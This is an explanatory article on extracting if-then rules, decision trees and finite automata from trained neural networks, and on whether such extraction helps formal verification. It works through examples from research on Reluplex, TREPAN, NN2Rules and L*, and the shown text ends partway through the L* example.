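# Extracting Rules and Programs from Trained Neural Networks, and Whether It Makes Them Verifiable

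## What does it mean to extract a program from a neural network, and what would that make checkable?

Program extraction is the attempt to turn a trained neural network into something that a person can read and a proof tool can check, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, a finite automaton or ordinary code. A neural network is a kind of program, but it consists almost entirely of numbers. Training sets them automatically from examples, and nobody writes down what each one is for. Even if the network does its job well, an engineer who has to show that it will never take some dangerous action can learn little from reading those numbers.

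*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first rule-extraction method to 1988 and reviews 89 papers. Most of the methods in those papers suit only networks with few layers. Some researchers now propose converting the most advanced AI systems into verified code.

### One unit and one rule

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In a feedforward network, the values travel one way, from the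 input layer through the hidden layers to the output. An older and simpler type of unit outputs 1 if its total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

For example, a threshold unit might have five inputs, each either on (1) or off (0). Three of the inputs have weight 4, the other two have weight 0.3, and the threshold is 7. Two heavy inputs contribute 8, which exceeds the threshold, but one heavy input and both light inputs contribute only 4.6. So the unit outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the three heavy inputs are on. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call this an M-of-N rule.

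Here the single unit is the original network, meaning the trained network we start from, and the rule is the extracted program. The rule replaces five weights and a threshold with one short sentence that leaves out the light inputs. This makes it easy to answer questions about the unit. For example, we can see without arithmetic that it cannot output 1 when two of the heavy inputs are off.

Whether the rule matches the unit depends on the domain, the stated set of inputs over which a claim holds. The two agree on all 32 combinations of on and off, but not always when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. For example, if each heavy input is 0.6, the total is 7.2, so the unit outputs 1 even though no input is fully on.

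In a network with thousands of units, each feeding the next layer, one rule per unit would be about as hard to read as the weights. Extraction methods therefore have to compress, and they differ in whether they examine the network's internals or only send it inputs and record the outputs.

### How close is the match?

A program is equivalent to a network if the two give identical outputs on every input in the domain. This is the strictest standard for outputs, and researchers can seldom establish it, so they usually report fidelity, which is how often the program and the network give the same output on a set of test inputs. Accuracy is how often an output is correct for the task, whether or not it matches the network's.

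Suppose a network sorts 1,000 X-rays into healthy and diseased and gets 900 right. One extracted program gives the same answer as the network every time, including its mistakes, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 90%. Another program gets all 1,000 right, so its accuracy is 100%, but its fidelity is only 90% because it disagrees with the network on the 100 images the network got wrong. A hospital choosing which program to run would take the more accurate one. An investigator studying how the network fails would learn nothing about those failures from that program, because it doesn't reproduce them. The first program's perfect fidelity doesn't prove that it is equivalent to the network, since the two were compared on only these 1,000 X-rays.

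A causally faithful program must reflect the steps by which the network reaches its output, as well as match that output. A table listing all 32 input combinations and their results is equivalent to the threshold unit, but nothing in it corresponds to weighting the inputs and adding them up. The two-of-three rule comes closer because it picks out the inputs that determine the output and treats them as interchangeable, as they are in the unit.

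### What there is to prove

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the system meets its specification on every input in the domain. A single counterexample, an input on which the system violates the specification, is enough to refute that claim.

Many tasks have no full specification. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize a cat correctly, which is why people train networks for such tasks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) similarly notes that, with a precise definition, one would probably not need the network. Verifiers therefore check partial properties. Robustness requires that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. Safety properties rule out particular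 bad outcomes. For example, a collision-avoidance network must advise a right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. Extraction does not remove this difficulty, because even a perfectly readable program for recognizing cats would have no definition of a cat to be checked against.

### Proving things about the network itself

Extraction is worthwhile only if it does something that direct verification cannot do, or cannot do efficiently. Direct verification has improved a great deal since *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, developed as a prototype for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

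Reluplex is a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying given constraints or proves that none exists. It relies on the fact that a ReLU has two states, active (the total passes through) and inactive (the output is zero), and is linear in each. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, checking whether any input violates the property means solving a set of linear constraints, which standard software does quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations of states, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex therefore starts without fixing the states, repairs ReLUs whose inputs and outputs don't match as it goes, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repeated repairs. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds on the rest determined their states.

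Verification was still slow. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours total, and ran out of time on the other four.

There is a reason to expect such trouble. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means that it belongs to a large family of search problems for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. Katz and colleagues argued this from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each demanding that at least one of three conditions hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes a clause:

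y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if any of the three conditions holds and 0 if none does. The verification question is whether the results for n clauses can add up to n, so a verifier that always answered quickly would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps they found in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and one output. This hardness applies to the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify.

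The leading tools now work by bound propagation, which pushes a whole set of inputs through the network at once. In the threshold unit, for example, if two heavy inputs are 0 and the other three take any values between 0 and 1, the total lies between 0 and 4.6, which is below the threshold. This single calculation covers infinitely many inputs. Over many layers, simple ranges grow too wide because they ignore how the units vary together. Better methods track richer shapes such as zonotopes, which preserve the linear relations between values and over-approximate a ReLU whose state is uncertain (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026). If the resulting bound is too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, which is called branch-and-bound.

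Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, which had a time limit of about two minutes each. The table shows some of the winner's results.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
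|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct advice in stated encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region of encoded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Label survives pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
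| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Parameter count seems to be a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is nearly two thousand times the size of the vision transformers, yet the tool proved every VGG-16 property it was given. The comparison somewhat favors VGG-16, because some of its problems change only a single pixel, while the transformer set leaves out cases that a simple method can prove. But transformers, the design behind today's language models, also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result is uncertain because the set contains almost no problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard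 to detect, and because ACT received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

Most of these image properties are also local, meaning each covers only images close to one particular picture. The sentence classifiers are tiny networks that take sentences already encoded as 30 numbers, and the proofs don't cover the much larger language model that does the encoding.

For a language model itself, even stating a manageable domain is hard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier limited to querying the model may have to try every one, so the domain needs some structure that a proof can exploit. Existing bounds on the inside of a language model are narrow. The experiments in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cover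 attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. In one test, with perturbations of size 0.005, the new method certified 85.4% of cases, while CROWN, an established bound-propagation method, certified 0.2%. These guarantees concern where attention goes under tiny disturbances and fall far short of guaranteeing anything about what the model writes.

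### Three uses for an extracted program

The most direct use of an extracted program is to run it in place of the original network. A proof about the program is then a proof about the system in use, provided that the compiler and hardware work correctly. Fidelity to the network matters only indirectly, because the network was presumably good at the task and the program has to be good at it too. The new system loses any skill that the extraction failed to capture.

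Verifying a program that replaces a network does not verify the original network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) states that the object it verifies at the scale of GPT-2 is a constructed artifact, and that the original model's own mechanism remains unverified. The ACAS Xu networks, which are themselves replacements, show that a replacement can differ from the original. Their designers built them to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and Reluplex found an input on which a network and the table disagreed.

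If the network stays in service, the program can act as a stand-in for it during the proof. This takes a bound on the difference between the two. Write f(x) for the network's output and g(x) for the program's, and suppose the specification requires f(x) ≤ c for every x in the domain. It is enough to prove two things over that whole domain:

g(x) ≤ c − ε and |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

If the extracted program g satisfies g(x) ≤ c − ε and the network f satisfies f(x) ≤ g(x) + ε for every input x in the domain, then f(x) ≤ c throughout the domain. The program has to meet a limit stricter by ε than the network's, to allow for the difference between them. A fidelity score cannot replace the proof that f(x) ≤ g(x) + ε, because a single unsampled input with a large difference would invalidate the argument.

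One benchmark in the 2026 competition poses this problem. The network steers a taxiing aircraft, and the researchers who proposed the benchmark had approximated it with a set of linear models, each valid in its own region. The tools had to decide whether the network's output stays within a stated margin of the linear model's. Nine tools solved all 60 cases, proving 59 and finding a counterexample in one. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, which makes verification easier. Proving the bound is a verification problem about the original network, with the same worst-case difficulty, so a stand-in saves effort only when the bound is easier to prove than the specification, or when one bound can serve many specifications.

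An extracted program can also guide a proof about the original network by suggesting which cases to separate and which quantities to bound. Every step of the proof is checked against the network's real weights, so a wrong program can waste time but cannot make a false claim look proved. Causal faithfulness is most valuable in this role, because a proof that follows the network's actual steps is more likely to be short.

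A checker can test the threshold unit by running all 32 inputs, but the rule allows a two-line proof: at least two heavy inputs give a total of 8 or more, and at most one gives 4.6 or less. The rule omits the light inputs, but the proof has to account for them, because the second line holds only if together they add no more than 0.6. An explanation of a large network leaves out far more parts, and a proof has to bound the effect of all of them.

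## How are if-then rules and decision trees extracted from feedforward networks?

In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted extraction methods by how much they use the network's internals. Decompositional methods find rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine these into rules that link the network's inputs to its outputs. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to the outputs it produces for given inputs. Eclectic methods mix the two, for example by examining individual units but writing rules that go straight from input to output.

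El Mekkaoui and colleagues summarize the taxonomy's four other dimensions: the form of the rules, whether the method needs a special kind of network or training, the quality of the rules, and the computing time. Quality includes accuracy, fidelity, consistency (whether rules from separate training runs give the same predictions), and comprehensibility, which researchers usually measure by counting rules and conditions.

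Whether an extraction method uses the network's internals matters most for verification. Someone who derives a rule from the weights may be able to prove that it holds for every input. A rule fitted to sampled outputs has no such proof until someone checks it against the weights.

### From weights to rules

Some of the earliest unit-by-unit methods search for sets of inputs that are enough to switch a unit on. Towell and Shavlik (1993) call this the subset method in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. The earlier threshold unit can serve as an example again. It has three heavy inputs, A, B and C, with weight 4, two light inputs, D and E, with weight 0.3, and a threshold of 7. The search tries single inputs first, but none reaches 7, so it moves on to pairs. A and B add up to 8, as do A and C, and B and C, so each of these pairs is enough whatever the other inputs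 are. Larger sets either contain one of these pairs, which makes them redundant, or fall short, like A, D and E with 4.6. The search ends with three rules: the unit is on if A and B are on, if A and C are on, or if B and C are on.

An input with a negative weight can switch a unit off. For each rule, the search therefore also looks for sets of negatively weighted inputs that would cancel it, and adds the condition that the inputs in any such set are not all on.

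Each additional input doubles the number of subsets. Five inputs have 32 subsets, while the 228 inputs of one network that Towell and Shavlik studied have more than 10^68. Programs therefore limit the search. In 1988, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule but, according to Towell and Shavlik, still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

Many of these rules are variations on one pattern. If a unit turns on when any 10 of 20 equally weighted inputs are on, subset search produces 184,756 rules, one for each way of choosing 10 inputs. A single M-of-N rule covers them all. Towell and Shavlik's method, called MofN, looks for such rules directly in six steps:

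1. Group the inputs that have similar weights, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. In the example, A, B and C form one group, and D and E another.
2. Give every input in a group the group's average weight. Here this changes nothing, because the weights within each group are already equal.
3. Remove groups that make no difference. The heavy inputs contribute 0, 4, 8 or 12, and adding up to 0.6 from D and E never carries the total across 7, so the light group goes.
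4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, to repair any damage from the averaging and removal. The example needs no repair.
5. Write each unit as a weighted rule. Here the unit is on if 4 times the number of heavy inputs that are on is at least 7.
6. Simplify where possible. The result is "2 of A, B and C."

In a real network, steps 2 and 3 can make the rule disagree with the unit. Averaging changes the totals, and step 3 also removes any group that never affects a unit's state on the training examples, even if it would on other inputs. The method also treats every hidden unit as fully on or fully off, so small differences can build up from layer to layer.

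Towell and Shavlik made the task easier by starting with networks they could partly read. They turned a rough set of biological rules into a network, with most units standing for a named concept, and then trained it on examples. They assumed that training did not change what each unit stood for, so they could label the extracted rules with the original names.

They tested the method on recognizing promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene, and on finding splice junctions, the boundaries at which cells cut out superfluous DNA. On the training examples, the MofN rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. Rules from subset search matched the network 87% and 86% of the time, respectively, and there were 322 and 364 of them. From one promoter network with about 3,000 links, MofN extracted nine rules. These rules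 left out every condition about the twist of the DNA helix, which the original biological rules had required.

The MofN rules matched the networks much less often on examples that the networks got wrong, giving the same answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. On new examples, though, the rules were about as accurate as the networks, and in some tests more accurate. Towell and Shavlik think this is because extraction removes small weights that had fitted quirks of the training data. The rules could therefore reasonably replace the networks, but they would be of little use for studying the networks' mistakes.

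### Learning a tree by querying the network

A decision tree applies a test at each internal node, follows the branch for the result, and gives its output at a leaf. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that builds such trees from trained networks without examining their weights.

TREPAN starts with the network's training examples but replaces their labels with the network's predictions. At each node, it also generates new inputs by drawing a random value for each feature from its distribution in the training data, restricted to values consistent with the answers that lead to the node. The network labels these inputs too. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree because each question divides the data, but TREPAN can generate as many as needed. In these experiments, it considered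 at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. But because it draws each feature separately, it ignores most of the correlations between features. Some of the inputs it generates may therefore combine values that never occur together in practice, such as a young child's age with an elderly man's medical history.

To choose a question, TREPAN first finds the single condition that best separates the network's classes. It then tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping the number of conditions that must hold or raising it by one. For the threshold unit, it might start with "A is on," move to "2 of A and B," and arrive at "2 of A, B and C." The last question separates the two outputs perfectly, so the tree needs one question and two leaves. A tree that tests one input at a time needs five questions and six leaves.

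TREPAN decides which node to expand next by scoring each one:

score = share of inputs reaching the node × (1 − fidelity at the node)

For example, a node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. A node that only 10% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. A node becomes a leaf when the queries show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it belong to one class. Even a leaf that passes this test can contain exceptions, and the test doesn't measure how dangerous they would be. TREPAN also stops once the tree has 15 internal nodes.

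Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. They compared its trees with those from C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, TREPAN | Internal nodes, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
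| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The trees extracted from networks were smaller and more accurate than the trees learned from data, although the accuracy difference was not statistically significant for promoters. The extracted trees asked somewhat more complex questions, since one M-of-N question can mention several features. Fidelity was measured this time on new examples, and the trees still often disagreed with the networks, about one time in seven on promoters. TREPAN needs only answers to queries, so it works with any classifier, and researchers have since used similar methods to extract trees from control policies.

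Queries can also produce rules that are quick to check later. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks* (2022) uses queries to learn Horn rules, in which a set of conditions leads to at most one conclusion. It uses this form because a computer can reason with Horn rules in polynomial time, so the time grows fairly slowly with the size of the rule set. On medical records of liver cancer patients, the method ran twice as fast as a program that learns decision trees incrementally. However, fast reasoning about the rules does not make it easier to prove that they match the network.

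### Early rules with proofs

Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, introduced validity interval analysis, a way to prove rules about a network whose units don't stand for separate concepts. Each rule has the form "if every input lies in its stated range, the class is C." To prove a rule, the method assumes that the inputs lie in those ranges but the output belongs to another class. It then works forward and backward through the layers, using linear programming to narrow the range of values that each unit could have. If no possible values remain for some unit, the assumption was false and the rule holds for every input in the ranges. The method resembles the bound propagation in today's verifiers.

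The threshold unit shows how to generalize a single example into such a rule. Suppose inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and start with A and B at 1 and the rest at 0. The unit is on whatever the values of C, D and E, so the rule can drop them. A and B can both fall to 0.875, where their weighted sum is exactly 7. This proves the rule that if A and B are both at least 0.875, the unit is on.

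That rule misses the earlier input in which A, B and C are each 0.6, so covering that input takes another rule. No finite list of such rules can cover every input that turns the unit on, because each rule covers a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the unit's boundary is slanted.

Thrun ran into the same difficulty with a network that modeled a robot arm. The rules had to separate safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. One rule, consisting of two upper limits on joint angles, covered 17.1% of all configurations. Later rules added much less:

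| Number of rules | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Rules became narrower near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, where an operator would most want a guarantee. The method can also fail to prove a true rule because it analyzes each layer separately, which makes its ranges too wide. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that every network has an accurate, compact rule set.

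D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, proved that their extraction method is sound, which means that every rule it produces is true of the network. Their rules are nonmonotonic, so a conclusion can lapse when another fact becomes known, much as an input with a negative weight can switch off a unit that was on. They reported very high fidelity in tests on standard examples and real applications. Soundness alone doesn't guarantee high fidelity. Thrun's 10,000 rules are all true of the network, but they don't cover 15.6% of the arm's configurations. A sound method is also complete if its rules account for everything the network does.

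### Why exact extraction is hard

Golea studied the computational complexity of rule extraction in a 1996 technical report, *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*. In many cases, extracting rules from a network is NP-hard, and so is learning them directly from data.

The network that Katz and colleagues used to encode 3-SAT shows one reason. Given inputs of 0 or 1, it can check whether all the clauses hold. Suppose a program could quickly turn any such network into an equivalent list of if-then rules, each with conditions that don't contradict one another. The clauses can all hold exactly when at least one rule outputs "yes." Looking for such a rule is easy, so the program would give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

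Sometimes there are too many rules to write down, however much time the program has. For example, a fairly small network can compute whether an odd number of its inputs are on. Changing any one input changes the answer, so every rule has to include every input. With 30 inputs, a list of conjunctions needs more than 500 million rules.

The length also depends on how the rules are represented. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that standard decision trees can need exponentially many leaves for patterns like this one and for conditions on how many inputs are on. Decision diagrams avoid much of this growth by letting branches merge. For "at least 10 of 20 inputs are on," a tree that tests one input at a time needs 352,716 leaves. A diagram can merge all branches with the same number of inputs tested and the same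 number found on, so it needs only 110 decision nodes.

Rules extracted with little computation, by queries or guesswork, can still be hard to prove correct afterward. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies three questions that such a proof would have to settle: whether the rules are true of the network, whether they ever contradict each other, and whether they determine an output for every input. Most of these checks are co-NP-complete. A single counterexample shows that a rule fails, but no known method can quickly confirm every correct rule. These are worst-case results, like those for direct verification.

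### Converting the whole network exactly

Every ReLU network is equivalent to a decision tree. The tree first tests whether each first-layer unit's total is positive, one unit at a time. Once the results show which of those units are active, each total in the second layer is a linear formula in the original inputs and can be tested the same way. At each leaf, the state of every ReLU is known, so the network's output is also a single linear formula.

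With 20 ReLUs, the tree could have as many as 2^20 leaves, or 1,048,576, one for each pattern of active and inactive units. Often, most of those patterns cannot occur. Take a network with two inputs and one layer of 20 ReLUs. Each ReLU divides the plane of possible inputs with a straight line, active on one side and inactive on the other. The first line makes two regions. Each new line crosses every earlier line at most once, so the second adds at most two regions, the third at most three, and so on. Twenty lines make at most

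1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions,

where 190 is the number of pairs of lines, and so the largest possible number of crossings. For n ReLUs in one layer and d inputs, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) to C(n, d). With 10 inputs instead of two, the same 20 ReLUs can make 616,666 regions. A layer of 300 ReLUs, as many as an ACAS Xu network has in total, can divide a space of five inputs into about 20 billion. Further layers can subdivide these regions again.

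Even a small exact tree may explain little, because each question involves a weighted sum of all the inputs. The threshold unit is already an exact tree with one question, whether 4A + 4B + 4C + 0.3D + 0.3E is at least 7, but that tree is no easier to understand than the unit.

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts exact rules about individual features by accepting only categorical inputs. Earlier unit-by-unit methods treated hidden units as on or off, which doesn't suit ReLUs because an active ReLU can output any positive number. NN2Rules instead describes each unit by a list of rules, each paired with a linear formula that gives the unit's output when the rule applies.

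One example is a network that classifies a tomato as ripe or not from its color (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden ReLUs, and its output is "ripe" if the sum of their outputs is at least 1. Each ReLU outputs 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big and 0 for any other tomato, so the sum is either 2 or 0. The network therefore reduces to the rule "ripe if red and either medium or big."

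For larger networks, NN2Rules starts with the first layer and finds the combinations of feature values that make each unit active or inactive. For each unit in the next layer, it combines one rule from each unit that feeds it and discards contradictory combinations. For each remaining combination, it adds up the linear formulas and finds when the total is positive. Every rule tests the features in the same fixed order, which makes rules quick to combine but often splits one broad rule into several narrow ones.

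Lal and Mithal applied NN2Rules to networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. The full rule lists have 100% fidelity by construction. Lal and Mithal also tested shorter lists, which keep only the rules that apply to at least one training example. The table counts only the rules for the positive class.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Fidelity, short list | Fidelity on the network's errors, short list |
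|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The exact list of rules for the income network is far too long to read, even though the network has only nine hidden units. The car network's list is shorter, with 182 rules. Dropping 19 of them has little apparent effect on overall fidelity, but on new examples that the network gets wrong, the shortened list matches the network's answer only about half the time. Rules that no training example uses can still describe how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, so an auditor looking for faults would need to keep them.

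The guarantee is also easier to obtain here because these domains are small. The largest has 108,864 possible inputs, few enough to run them all through the network and record the outputs in a table. NN2Rules compresses that table to about 12% of its length. Numerical inputs such as age must first be binned (three bins per feature in these tests), so the result is exact only for a network trained on binned data.

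### Better trees, and whether to extract at all

TREPAN builds its tree greedily, choosing one question at a time and never reconsidering it. Newer methods search for the best tree of a given size and can prove that no better one exists. Vidal and Ferry report that switching from greedy trees to optimal ones improved accuracy on new data by a few percentage points in several studies. Finding an optimal tree is NP-hard in general, but solvers for one widely used type of optimization problem have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. Some methods save time by optimizing only the upper part of the tree and growing the rest greedily.

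Most of these methods learn from labeled data, so one could use a network's outputs as the labels. The result would be the tree of that size with the highest fidelity to the network on those examples, but the proof of optimality would not extend to other inputs.

Exact replacement works better when the original model is made of trees. A born-again tree is the smallest single decision tree that gives the same output as a forest on every input. The forest's splits already divide the inputs into boxes, so the search only has to find the smallest tree that gives the forest's output in each box. A neural network with continuous inputs usually has slanted boundaries, so a tree that tests one feature at a time cannot match it exactly.

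Optimal trees also weaken an old argument for extraction. Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's, but on three of their four tasks the advantage was only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points. An optimal search can gain about as much without a network. Vidal and Ferry note that many models often perform almost equally well on the same task. In such cases, an engineer can choose a readable model from the start and need not show that it matches a network. This works less well for complex prediction tasks, where Vidal and Ferry say even optimal single trees are rarely competitive. A small tree extracted from a network that does well on such a task would probably also lose much of the network's accuracy.

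## Can a recurrent network be turned into a finite automaton?

A feedforward network takes inputs of one fixed size. A recurrent network can read a sequence of any length, such as a sentence or a log of events, one symbol at a time. Between symbols it keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state. At each step it computes a new state from the old state h and the next symbol x, and a second function turns the state into an output y:

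hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) and yₜ = g(hₜ)

In most of the work below, the output is simply "accept" or "reject."

A finite automaton works the same way but has only a finite number of states. For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of a's needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far." It starts in "even," switches state at every a, ignores every b, and accepts the string if it finishes in "even." A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton recognizes exactly.

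Automata suit formal verification because a claim about infinitely many strings can be checked on a small graph. To prove that an automaton never accepts a string with some forbidden pattern, a program pairs it with a second automaton that detects the pattern, then searches the reachable pairs of states to confirm that both automata never accept at once. A network's hidden state can take far too many values for such a search.

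### Dividing the state space into cells

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, noticed that the hidden states of a well-trained network tend to form clusters, and treated the clusters as the states of an automaton. Their method divides the range of each of the N state units into q equal intervals, which makes q^N cells. It starts in the cell that contains the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol, and records which cell the new state falls in. Each newly visited cell becomes an automaton state, and the first hidden state to reach it represents the whole cell in later steps. When no symbol leads to a new cell, a standard procedure merges automaton states that give the same result for every later input.

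Different values of q can give different automata, and several of these may classify every training string correctly. Omlin and Giles recommended taking the smallest of these, which in their experiments also had the lowest q. They tested this on networks with eight state units that had learned a language with a 10-state automaton, and they trained 25 networks on each set of examples. The table shows the average error on random strings of 1,000 symbols.

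| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With enough training data, the smallest automaton was almost perfect, and more accurate than the network. Small errors in the network's state build up over a long string until it misclassifies, while the automaton moves to one of a fixed set of states at every step, so these errors can't accumulate. Like Towell and Shavlik's rules, the automaton could replace the network but would not reliably show where the network makes mistakes, since the two disagree on at least 4.5% of these long strings.

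### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that automata found in this way can be illusions, because hidden states that share a cell may later behave differently. Kolen ran a network with three state units from 1,000 starting points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region where the network's states settle. Smaller cells would only delay the split. An automaton built from the cells would seem to behave at random, even though the network is deterministic.

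Kolen also argued that the result depends on the observer. Suppose an observer notes at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. Each turn produces a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. No finite automaton can describe the set of records from wheels of every speed, but a context-free grammar, which is one level more complex, can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the records from the same wheels need a still more complex type of grammar.

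The wheel argument is weaker for a network that classifies strings. The network's designers have fixed the input symbols and the boundary between "accept" and "reject," so the set of strings it accepts doesn't depend on anyone's choice of cells. If that set is regular, exactly one smallest automaton recognizes it. This follows from the definition of a state that Kolen uses, under which two states are the same if they produce the same outputs for all future inputs.

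There is also evidence that some networks organize themselves like automata. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a 1996 proof by Casey that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must arrange its states to correspond with the language's automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, observed this during training. They trained a network with 100 hidden units to report whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s, using examples of at most 10 symbols. The network first developed a separate state for every training string. Then, just as the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and all 103,460 merged pairs required the same outputs on every continuation in the data. Once a finite set of states remained, the network was correct on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. It still had far more states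 than it needed, but minimization reduced them to the two-state automaton for this task. With too little data, or with large initial weights, the states didn't merge and the network memorized its examples. Other methods translate such automata into Python code.

Some recurrent networks have no exactly equivalent finite automaton. Wiles, Blair and Bodén show in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn to process languages that no finite automaton can. The network's dynamics matter a great deal if it stays in use, though Kolen conceded that they may not matter to an engineer who discards the network after extraction.

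### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) identifies states by their future outputs, so it needs no cells. It relies on a "teacher" to answer two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is right, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample. If the language is regular and all the answers are correct, L* always finds the smallest automaton, in a number of steps polynomial in the automaton's size and the length of the longest counterexample. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of the algorithm.

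*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) illustrates L* with the strings that have an even number of a's and also an even number of b's. A run could go like this:

1. Membership queries show that the language includes the empty string but not "a" or "b." At least two states are therefore needed.
2. After queries on "aa" and "ab," L* proposes a two-state automaton in which "a" and "b" lead to the same rejecting state.
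3. This automaton wrongly rejects "bb," so the teacher returns "bb" as a counterexample. Adding a b to "a" gives a rejected string, while adding a b to "b" gives an accepted one, so "a" and "b" must lead to different states. L* adds "then b" to its list of tests.
4. The next proposal has three states and wrongly accepts "aba." This shows that "ab" and "a" lead to different states, and L* adds the test "then a."

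The results now fill this table:

| String so far | Nothing more | Then b | Then a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject |
| a | reject | reject | accept |
| b | reject | accept | reject |
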